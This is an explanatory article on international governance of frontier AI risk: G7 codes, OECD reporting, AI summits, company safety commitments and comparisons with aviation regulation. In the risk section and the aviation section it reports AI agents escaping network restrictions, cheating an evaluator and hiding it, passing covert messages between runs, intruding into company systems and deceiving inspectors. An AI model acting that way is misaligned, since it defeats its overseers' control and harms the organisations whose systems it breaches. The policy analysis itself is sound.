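# International governance of AI risk, compared with the control of nuclear and other dangerous technologies

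## What international control of a technology consists of

International governance of AI risk consists of the agreements, institutions and working practices through which governments try to limit the cross-border harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do. The field is young. Since 2023, the G7 group of wealthy democracies, a series of AI summits and the United Nations have issued statements, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risk and open a channel for incidents. Almost none of these texts is legally binding. By contrast, states control older dangerous technologies, such as nuclear material, chemical weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals, through treaties, some of them with inspectors. People who want firmer control of AI usually start from those precedents. Judging the comparison requires knowing which risks governments have in mind,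 what kinds of promises states can make to each other, and what makes those promises work.

### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike software built for one job, the same general-purpose model can write a computer program, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, singled out this range of uses as the difference between frontier AI and conventional tools. Because the most capable models change over time, a rule for frontier models also has to specify how to recognise one next year.

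President Trump dislikes the term "AI", and since September 2026 American government documents have called the technology in general "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House announced a dialogue with China on SI, while the Chinese government announced the same dialogue as one on AI. Neither side meant superintelligence in the older sense of AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields.

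Governments name three kinds of risk. In misuse, a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or working on a biological weapon. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the model fails by inventing a fact, writing faulty code or giving bad advice that someone follows. In a loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the first AI summit, instead groups accidents and loss of control as "malfunctions" and adds a category of systemic risks, such as damage to the labour market.

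Loss of control was the last of the three to become firmly established in the diplomacy of 2026. In May the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) listed design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and misuse by malicious actors, but not loss of control. By November it was in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published with the names of five other governments.

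An incident that summer helps to explain the change. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for losing control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment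 that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written in a review he also chaired that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. The two statements are closer than they look, because the February review used evidence from before December 2025 and a stricter definition of loss of control. It used the term only for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, while the panel asked only whether humans can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. People did stop the agents in the summer of 2026, so control was never lost by the review's definition. The panel was worried about the next, more capable agents, and it did not estimate the probability of severe loss of control.

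A risk is existential when it threatens human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Most of what governments worry about is less severe. People would recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacked out a country for a week, disastrous as it would be. Even a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would probably not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. Misuse can be an existential risk in the most extreme cases. Loss of control meets the definition more readily because, in the strict sense of the term, it is irreversible. Governments tend to use milder language. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by 22 leaders and ministers that the President of the Republic of Finland published in September, refers to "serious risks to safety and security".

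### From communiqué to treaty

The name of an international document does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a glossary from 1999, says that the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties and must have the power to make treaties, and that the agreement must be in writing and governed by international law. Intention matters most. The 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration is not, because the states behind it wanted only to state aspirations.

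Written commitments without legal force are called soft law. A state that breaks one may lose standing or goodwill, but it has breached no legal duty. Nearly everything governments have agreed on AI is soft law, and it comes in four common forms.

A communiqué, also called a joint statement or ministerial declaration, is a text that leaders or ministers agree on and issue at the end of a meeting. Everyone present has to accept the wording, so a single objector can weaken it. When the G7's digital ministers met under France's presidency, Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reported that the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States and that the text addressed it only in terms of energy consumption. The commitments in a communiqué are usually modest and often amount to work for a state's own officials. At their Evian summit in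 June 2026, the G7 leaders said they would have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

A chair's statement commits the other participants to even less. The country in the chair issues it in its own name, typically because the participants could not agree on a joint text or had no time to negotiate one. The G7 digital ministers' online meeting of 20 October 2026 ended with a chair's statement on AI security (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

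A voluntary code lists practices, usually for companies, that each company may adopt or decline. The best-known one for AI is the code from the G7's Hiroshima process. A government that endorses a code is obliged, at most, to encourage companies to follow it.

A political declaration is the form of agreement most easily mistaken for a treaty. Its signatories endorse shared aims and often invite others to join later. The wording can be strong, as in the Paris text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, where the signatories "commit today to establishing a structured framework for cooperation". But the signatories include six governments, four civil-society organisations and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is not a treaty, because companies have no power to make one.

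Soft law is still useful. Governments can agree on it in weeks, without asking a parliament, and it sometimes becomes binding. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force at first, but the United Nations Treaty Collection notes that some of its provisions reflected customary international law or later became part of it. Customary law consists of practices that states have come to accept as obligatory.

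Negotiators first settle the text of a treaty, and then states sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has signed is not yet bound by its terms, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, gives the same rule. The state later consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass the laws it needs to comply. In the United States, approval requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Some simpler treaties bind states on signature, without ratification. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

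A treaty becomes law for the states that have consented to it only when it enters into force, and most treaties with many parties require a minimum number of ratifications first. Some also require ratification by particular states, which lets those states delay entry into force. A state can reduce its own obligations through a reservation, a statement that certain provisions will not apply to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose.

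This process can be slow. The 1969 Vienna Convention took more than ten years to enter into force, in January 1980. That is years longer than the whole period of AI diplomacy since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The convention's 1986 companion, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force thirteen years later, when the UN published its glossary. A quicker route is for states to agree first on a general framework treaty and then add protocols with specific duties. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals followed its framework treaty by two years.

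A regime is all the rules, organisations and practices by which states jointly control a matter. The nuclear regime, for example, centres on the Non-Proliferation Treaty but also includes the IAEA's inspectors and the practices of the governments that supply nuclear equipment. A regime can also include a good deal of soft law. A treaty may never grow into a regime if nobody runs it.

### Who can bind whom

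Five bodies produce most of the texts on AI, and their powers differ greatly.

- **The G7** is a club of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union at the table. It has no founding treaty and cannot bind anyone.
- **The OECD** (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) has some forty members, mostly rich democracies. It can adopt decisions that bind them, but its principles on AI are a recommendation.
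- **The UN General Assembly** includes all 193 UN member states, with one vote each. Its resolutions on matters such as AI are recommendations, though it can set up bodies like the scientific panel.
- **The UN Security Council** has fifteen members, of which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent and hold a veto. It can bind every UN member when it acts against a threat to international peace.
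- **The Council of Europe** is a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. It drafts treaties, some of them open to countries elsewhere, and these bind only the states that ratify them.

The only body on this list that can impose a rule on an unwilling state cannot impose one on the United States or China, because either would veto it. Both countries would therefore have to consent to any binding rule on frontier AI.

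### Five elements, tried on civil aviation

Legal force is only part of what makes control work, since a non-binding commitment can be precise and closely monitored while a binding treaty can be too vague to violate. Five questions help identify these differences in any instrument, whatever its title.

1. **The rule.** What must the parties do, or not do?
2. **The thing controlled.** To what object or activity does the rule attach, and can an outsider recognise it?
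3. **Verification.** How does one party find out whether another keeps the agreement?
4. **The consequence of a breach.** What happens to a party that breaks the rule?
5. **Who is bound.** Which states or companies does the rule cover, and are the ones that matter most among them?

Civil aviation safety is a good example because its regime is old, peaceful and almost universal. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. The rule consists of ICAO's Standards and Recommended Practices, which cover matters such as crew licensing and aircraft operation. The rule allows exceptions, since a state that cannot meet a standard may instead tell ICAO how its own practice differs.

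According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its audits cover the laws, resources and other capacities with which each government oversees its own aviation industry, but not the airlines or airports themselves. Control therefore works at two levels, with ICAO checking the states and the states checking the airlines. An international body with a small staff could hardly do it any other way.

Verification came to civil aviation more than half a century after the convention. At ICAO's Assembly in 1992, members raised the concern that some states seemed unable to carry out their oversight duties. *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* recounts that the Assembly later ordered regular, mandatory audits of every member, which began in January 1999. Auditors work through a long list of questions about a state's system. The state's score, as the software company Aviatize explains,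 is the percentage of applicable questions answered satisfactorily. Anyone can compare the scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. The results of ICAO's separate security audits stay confidential, presumably because a public list of weak points would help attackers.

If the auditors find that a state's oversight is too weak to put the standards into effect, ICAO can record a "significant safety concern". It cannot fine the state or ground its aircraft, so any sanction comes from other governments. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states recognise each other's licences and certificates on the assumption that each issues them to at least ICAO's minimum standard. A bad audit undermines that assumption, Aviatize notes, and other governments may then bar the country's airlines from their airports.

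ICAO has 193 member states. By January 2025 its audit activities had reached 187 of them, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic, according to ICAO. Powerful states are audited too. ICAO audited the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) while lawmakers were criticising its oversight of Boeing, and The Air Current reported the absence of any significant safety concern as a win for the FAA.

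Aviation thus has an answer to all five questions, although its central organisation has almost no power to punish. The system works partly because a government gains little from unsafe aircraft, which carry its own citizens, and loses a lot if foreign airports turn its airlines away. A country that believes it is in a race for the most capable AI might see its interests differently. AI also differs from aviation technically. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, counts aviation among the fields that have made dangerous systems manageable by reporting incidents, letting outsiders examine them and using several layers of safeguards. She warns, though, that these methods may not be enough for AI agents as they become more autonomous and harder to monitor. In the summer of 2026 some AI agents also tried to deceive their inspectors, a problem that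 aircraft do not pose.

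## Voluntary codes: what the G7 has agreed on AI

The G7 cannot make binding rules, but it produced one of the first international codes for companies that develop advanced AI. Its later texts on AI risk mostly build on or refer to that code.

### The Hiroshima code

In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and started talks on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. By the end of October these talks, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, had produced guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and a code of conduct for developers. *The Gender Code* (2025), a study of how international AI texts treat gender, lists these as two of the process's four pillars. The other two are an analysis of priority risks and joint projects on tools and good practice.

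The code lists eleven actions that developers should take. These include looking for risks and reducing them before and after release, publishing what their models can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The risks they should look for include models helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also include models copying themselves or training other models, an early version of the worry about loss of control.

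Most of the actions concern how a company should approach a problem, and few set a result it must reach. A developer should take "appropriate measures" against risk, but the code requires no tests and sets no level of danger at which work must stop. *The Gender Code* found a general commitment to fairness and non-discrimination in the G7 code but no mention of gender, so a developer has to infer what fairness to women would require.

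### How companies report

In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and opened the reporting framework in February 2025.

A company can take part if it is based in a jurisdiction that meets at least one of the OECD's conditions. It answers questions built around the code's eleven actions, which the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* groups into areas such as risk management, risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. It then attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it must report again at least every 12 months and may be asked for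 more information in between. The OECD publishes the reports online.

The framework has no inspectors, so nobody checks a company's answers against its internal records or tests its models. The only consequence for a company that doesn't report is that the OECD's website doesn't list it. Companies that report are listed, but the OECD stresses that this is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

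In April 2025 the OECD published the first reports, from 19 organisations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, counted 25 on 4 May 2026 in its *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD launched version 2.0, which has a simpler process for small firms and is open to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it. By 2 October, 31 organisations had done so, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬. Seven of them were Japanese, the same number as in the first round.

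These numbers are a poor measure of control over frontier AI, partly because version 2.0 opened the framework to a wider group. Participation by the few companies that train frontier models matters more. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the developers that committed to the first round, but does not name Meta or any Chinese developer.

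Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of the first reports for the OECD. Leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and many organisations were working on more sophisticated evaluation methods, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, cites a less favourable outside review of the first round by Bogen and colleagues, who found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and difficult to compare or verify. Both assessments may be right, since companies could be doing more about safety while writing reports that don't allow outsiders to confirm it.

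*Unmitigated?* points out one weakness in the questions, which is that a company could describe its process for managing AI risks without naming any risk it faces or saying how it deals with it. The study credits version 2.0 with improvements but says reports should tie each safety measure to a particular risk. It also suggests that companies report against a fixed list of controls, such as the 72 subcategories in the risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Readers could then compare two companies line by line, though they would still have to trust each company's answers.

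### From safety to adoption

By the time the leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, their emphasis had moved towards getting people and firms to use AI. They did not issue a joint communiqué, which the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit* takes as evidence of divisions, particularly between the United States and the other members. They issued separate statements on single subjects instead. In "AI for Prosperity", they promised to "power AI now and into the future" and to drive the adoption of secure, responsible and trustworthy AI (G7, 2025), treating security mainly as a condition for growth.

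The digital ministers paid more attention to risk in their declaration of 29 May 2026, but they mostly endorsed existing work. They acknowledged the Hiroshima Process, commended the revised reporting framework and welcomed the work of the Friends Group, a voluntary group of the process's supporters that had grown to 69 countries and the European Union by August. Their main new step on risk was to say they "will initiate discussions" to make different ways of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They also wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to those risks.

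### The access order and the Evian summit

Two weeks later the United States made a binding decision on frontier AI. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models up to then. On 12 June, three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian in France, the US government barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from using them. It cited national security without specifying the concern. Anthropic then suspended both models for every customer, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Presumably it had no quick way of telling which users were American. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave no advance notice.

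America's allies had lost access to the models along with its rivals. Zach Meyers, research director at the Brussels think tank CERRE, told ABC News that the episode showed how Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position". Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney saw a need to "build out and diversify". European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen instead argued that Europe and the United States depend on each other. They use each other's technology and have linked financial systems, she said, so both gain if people can safely use the best models (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026).

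On 17 June, the last day of the summit, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and of smaller AI companies from the other member countries. According to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026), the G7 had held only one earlier formal summit session with business representatives, at Deauville in 2011.

The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to advanced American models, much as nuclear exporters decide who may buy reactor technology. The scheme would not limit how capable a model anyone may build, so it would do little about loss of control, which could begin inside the company that trains the model.

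President Emmanuel Macron of France, the host, told reporters in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026) that frontier models must not fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes or of people who threaten others' security, but that democracies should not respond by failing to cooperate with one another. He said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards and exchange information on security. Ministers were to finalise it in September.

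The leaders put much less in writing. They adopted nine statements at Evian, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, and none was about AI alone. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI, and that paragraph does not mention the access order or trusted partners.

Its first sentence shows how little such a text can commit anyone to. Citing the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models, the leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and potential risks of AI. The agenda includes productivity and labour markets. Leaders can instruct a minister, but central banks in the G7 are largely independent, so the leaders could do little more than ask. The word "further" implies that the officials were already discussing these subjects. The request sets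 no deadline and requires no report or recommendation, so the officials can meet it by continuing to talk about AI.

The leaders were more specific in their declaration on critical minerals at the same summit, where they aimed to cut their dependence on any single outside supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets to "under 60 per cent by 2030". This is also only an aim, but anyone can check in 2030 whether they met it.

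After the summit, Macron expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models. In mid-July, Bitter still described the trusted-partner programme as a reported initiative, and nobody seems to have announced its launch since. The order had a clearer effect on the thinking of the other members, who wanted American cooperation but also less dependence on it. Bitter writes that the order pushed technological sovereignty to the front of the G7's discussions, while members put money into their own AI and quantum programmes.

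Macron's platform also became less clearly defined over the summer. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked with his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). A month later, the G7 had set up neither the platform nor the organisation.

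### What the October statement settled

In the chair's statement from the digital ministers' online meeting on 20 October 2026, France listed cybersecurity problems and "unintended behaviour that can lead to loss-of-control scenarios" among the risks of frontier models. (The quotation is translated from the Japanese government's provisional version, as reported by 春夏冬.) The statement also listed misuse for malicious cyber activity and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, which had already been in the May declaration.

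The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage of their work, including before a model goes on the market. Such early measures would matter for loss of control, because the AI agents that broke out of their restrictions in the summer of 2026 did so during training and testing. The statement also mentions the need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, but it does not specify which incidents a developer would have to report, to whom or how quickly.

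The members considered several ways to improve their coordination, including "setting up a dedicated high-level group", which could help when something serious happens fast. They did not decide to set up the group.

The reason for wanting such a group is that the G7's four existing channels each deal with only part of the problem. They run through digital ministries, national cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. If an AI agent broke into the systems of several banks, all four could claim responsibility, and it would be unclear who was in charge.

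The closest thing to a conclusion was a preference for using existing bodies over founding a new one. The statement lists an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, several standards organisations, an OECD working group and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Even this cooperation with developers would be voluntary. The United States, which issued the access order, will chair the G7 next, in 2027, and will have a large say in whether the high-level group ever meets. The Paris call of November made a firmer promise, but not in the name of the G7.

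### Do members do what they promise?

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published yearly compliance reports since 1996. Its analysts select some of a summit's commitments, look for government action in public documents and news reports, and score each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. They then convert the average to a percentage, where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%, so a member that has only made a start gets 50%.

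The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments and found average compliance of 80%. Two of the 20 were about AI. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) covered one AI commitment.

| Summit | Commitment on AI | Score | Only partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% | France |
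| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |

Kirton, who directs the group, puts compliance with the AI, quantum and digital commitments from Kananaskis even higher, at 91% on average and 84% for the United States. His average falls to 74% when earlier summits are included. The 91% matches the mean for the six digital commitments that van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored. Four of those six were about the digital divide, quantum technology, and related skills and security.

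None of these scores concerns the safety of frontier AI. They show that governments keep promises to do things they already want to do, such as helping small firms use AI. The method also cannot separate action that a promise caused from action that would have happened anyway.

Vague wording doesn't fully explain the high scores. The lowest score for Kananaskis, 31%, was for a specific promise, to produce a roadmap for the critical minerals market. But in 2024 the members scored 100% for launching about $50 billion in loans to Ukraine, a promise that was also very specific and that they kept because they wanted to.

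Another weakness of soft law seems to be that a new government can drop a political promise without having to withdraw from a treaty. For the 2024 commitments, the United States scored 95% in December 2024 and 75% the following May, after a change of president. The other members' scores stayed level or rose over the same period.

The Toronto group also grades summits on how well their texts match goals its analysts set beforehand. In *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) gave Evian a B for strengthening cooperation on AI risk assessment, based mainly on the sentence that asks finance officials "to further discuss" AI. The grade depends on whether a communiqué mentions the subject, so it is not evidence that any risk has been reduced.

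### The five elements and the case for a weak code

The Hiroshima code and its reporting framework are the G7's strongest measures on AI risk, so it is fairest to apply the five elements to them.

The code's rules are its eleven actions, but their wording leaves each developer to judge what is appropriate. The code covers "advanced AI systems", which the G7 did not define by a test or an amount of computing power, so an outsider cannot always tell whether a given model is included. The only verification is the company's own statement. A breach has no formal consequence, though a company that published a false report might face embarrassment or, in some countries, action under consumer or securities law. Many of the most important American companies have chosen to report, but they can stop because the code is not binding.

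Unlike in civil aviation, nobody audits the governments on how well they oversee the companies.

China's absence is a separate problem. Bitter writes that the G7 framework excludes China altogether, and thinks Evian left open whether it can claim universal legitimacy. Getting more companies to report, or asking them better questions, would not change that. Kirton lists stopping China from winning the race in AI and quantum technology among the interests that unite all the G7 leaders, including President Trump. That shared aim works against including China. The G7 can still agree on export rules and shared defences, but it is badly placed to ask its main competitor to accept limits.

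Defenders of the G7 approach have a reasonable case as long as they do not claim that it controls anything. It is fast. The Hiroshima Process went from launch to a finished code in about five months, when few governments had any rules for generative AI. It also gives companies and officials in different countries a common list of topics and, increasingly, a common form for reporting on them. The OECD is aligning the questionnaire with other risk management systems so that companies do not have to describe the same practices in several incompatible ways. Kirton similarly argues that technology companies have their own reasons to want G7 governments to coordinate regulation, because they do not want to meet eight different sets of rules.

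The best argument for the code is that it can make national law, which has inspectors and fines, easier to write. A legislature that wants developers to report incidents can start from questions that many developers have already answered. The October statement noted that members' own approaches were converging in several respects. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the Hiroshima process, since the same companies, incidents and research influence all these governments. Japan's guidelines for AI businesses refer to the Hiroshima code, but they are also voluntary. The code would restrain a frontier developer only if a government made it mandatory, and the American government matters most here. The American access order, which was not based on the G7's work, removed two models from the market in about a day.

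## Joint declarations: the AI summits and the coalitions of 2026

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first of four AI summits, a wider forum for frontier AI than the G7. Both the United States and China took part. By the autumn of 2026, two coalitions of governments were going ahead without either country.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The 28 countries that met at Bletchley Park, along with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and named problems of control as one possible cause. They made milder promises, to study the risks together and to let each government decide for itself what policies to base on the results.

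At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU gave innovation and inclusiveness the same weight as safety. A larger group of ministers expressed more worry, describing models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission. They also planned to work out, before the next summit, the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

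The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. France called it an "AI Action Summit", and the participants signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but wrote nothing about catastrophic risk.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a young industry and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government thought the statement was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

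India, the first host from the developing world, held an "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration was mainly about access to computing power, skills and economic growth, and it left AI security largely to voluntary industry measures. The United States signed this one, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

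| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No participant | Yes, including problems of control |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | "Severe risks", including models that evade oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, United Kingdom | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first count | No major AI power | No |

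The number of signatories tripled while the warnings disappeared, partly because of who was hosting. For India and many of the countries that joined later, missing out on AI was a more immediate danger than losing control of it. The American government had also changed between Seoul and Paris. In the autumn of 2026, governments returned to the worry about loss of control that they had already put in writing in 2023 and 2024.

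### The promise to stop

Companies made the most demanding promise at any of the summits. In Seoul, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a safety framework that would work roughly as follows.

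1. The company decides which severe risks its models could pose and sets a threshold for each, above which the risk would be intolerable.
2. It tests its models to find out how close they are to a threshold.
3. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards, such as better protection of the model weights against theft.
4. If no safeguards can keep the remaining risk below the threshold, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

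Anthropic, for example, set one of its thresholds at a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon.

The fourth step is a rule about when to stop, which the Hiroshima code and the summit declarations lack. It applies to development as well as release, so it could in principle prevent a loss of control inside the company's own computers. But the company that sets the threshold also runs the tests and judges the results, and the commitments call for input from home governments only "as appropriate". A company could set its threshold so high, or define it so loosely, that it would never find that a model had crossed it.

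There was a case for leaving the thresholds to the companies in 2024. They had the models and most of the people who knew how to test them, and no government had better thresholds to propose. Once several frameworks were public, outsiders could also compare them.

### How well the companies kept it

The American evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies by December 2025, ten months after the deadline in the Seoul commitments. All 12 were among the commitments' 20 signatories. The other eight included the French company Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it in August 2025.

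*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low marks are not surprising. Stelling and colleagues found one gap that is more revealing than the overall scores. The companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken the promise in the fourth step.

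There is also no one responsible for deciding whether a company has kept its Seoul commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety information until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them, and the dispute went no further because the commitments set up no body to hear complaints.

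Two of the leading companies have since loosened their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models without adequate safety measures in place, but it dropped this as a unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

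Kaplan's argument is self-serving, but it describes the problem fairly. A company that stops at its threshold bears the whole loss, and the world is hardly safer if a rival trains an equally dangerous model a few months later. A promise to stop is much easier to keep when competitors are bound by it too, and under the Seoul commitments no company had the assurance that they were.

### A report and a network

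The summits also left behind two working bodies, which may turn out to matter more than the declarations.

At Bletchley, governments commissioned a review of the science of AI risk, modelled loosely on the reports that inform climate negotiations. It became the International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. The experts describe what researchers know and where they disagree but do not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments with different policies to support the report. The United States still withheld its support from the second edition, after backing the first.

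The other body is a network of national AI institutes, government offices that test frontier models and research better ways to test them. Britain and the United States founded the first two around the time of Bletchley. Ten governments and the EU agreed in Seoul to connect such institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

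The institutes run joint tests, in which several of them examine the same model and compare their results. These tests are necessary because a small change in how testers phrase a task, or in the tools they give a model, can change the score. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a rule based on capability thresholds would not last long under such disagreements.

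The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute, and the United States had replaced it with "standards and innovation". The network's new name probably made it easier for the American institute to stay in the network. The network cannot order a company to hand over or withdraw a model, whatever the results of its tests.

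### The Call for Control

The first coalition formed quickly. In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began calling other leaders. He argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

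On 21 September Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders signed it, though news reports and campaigners often give 22 as the number of countries. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 20 countries. Finland signed twice, through its president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and it remains open to others.

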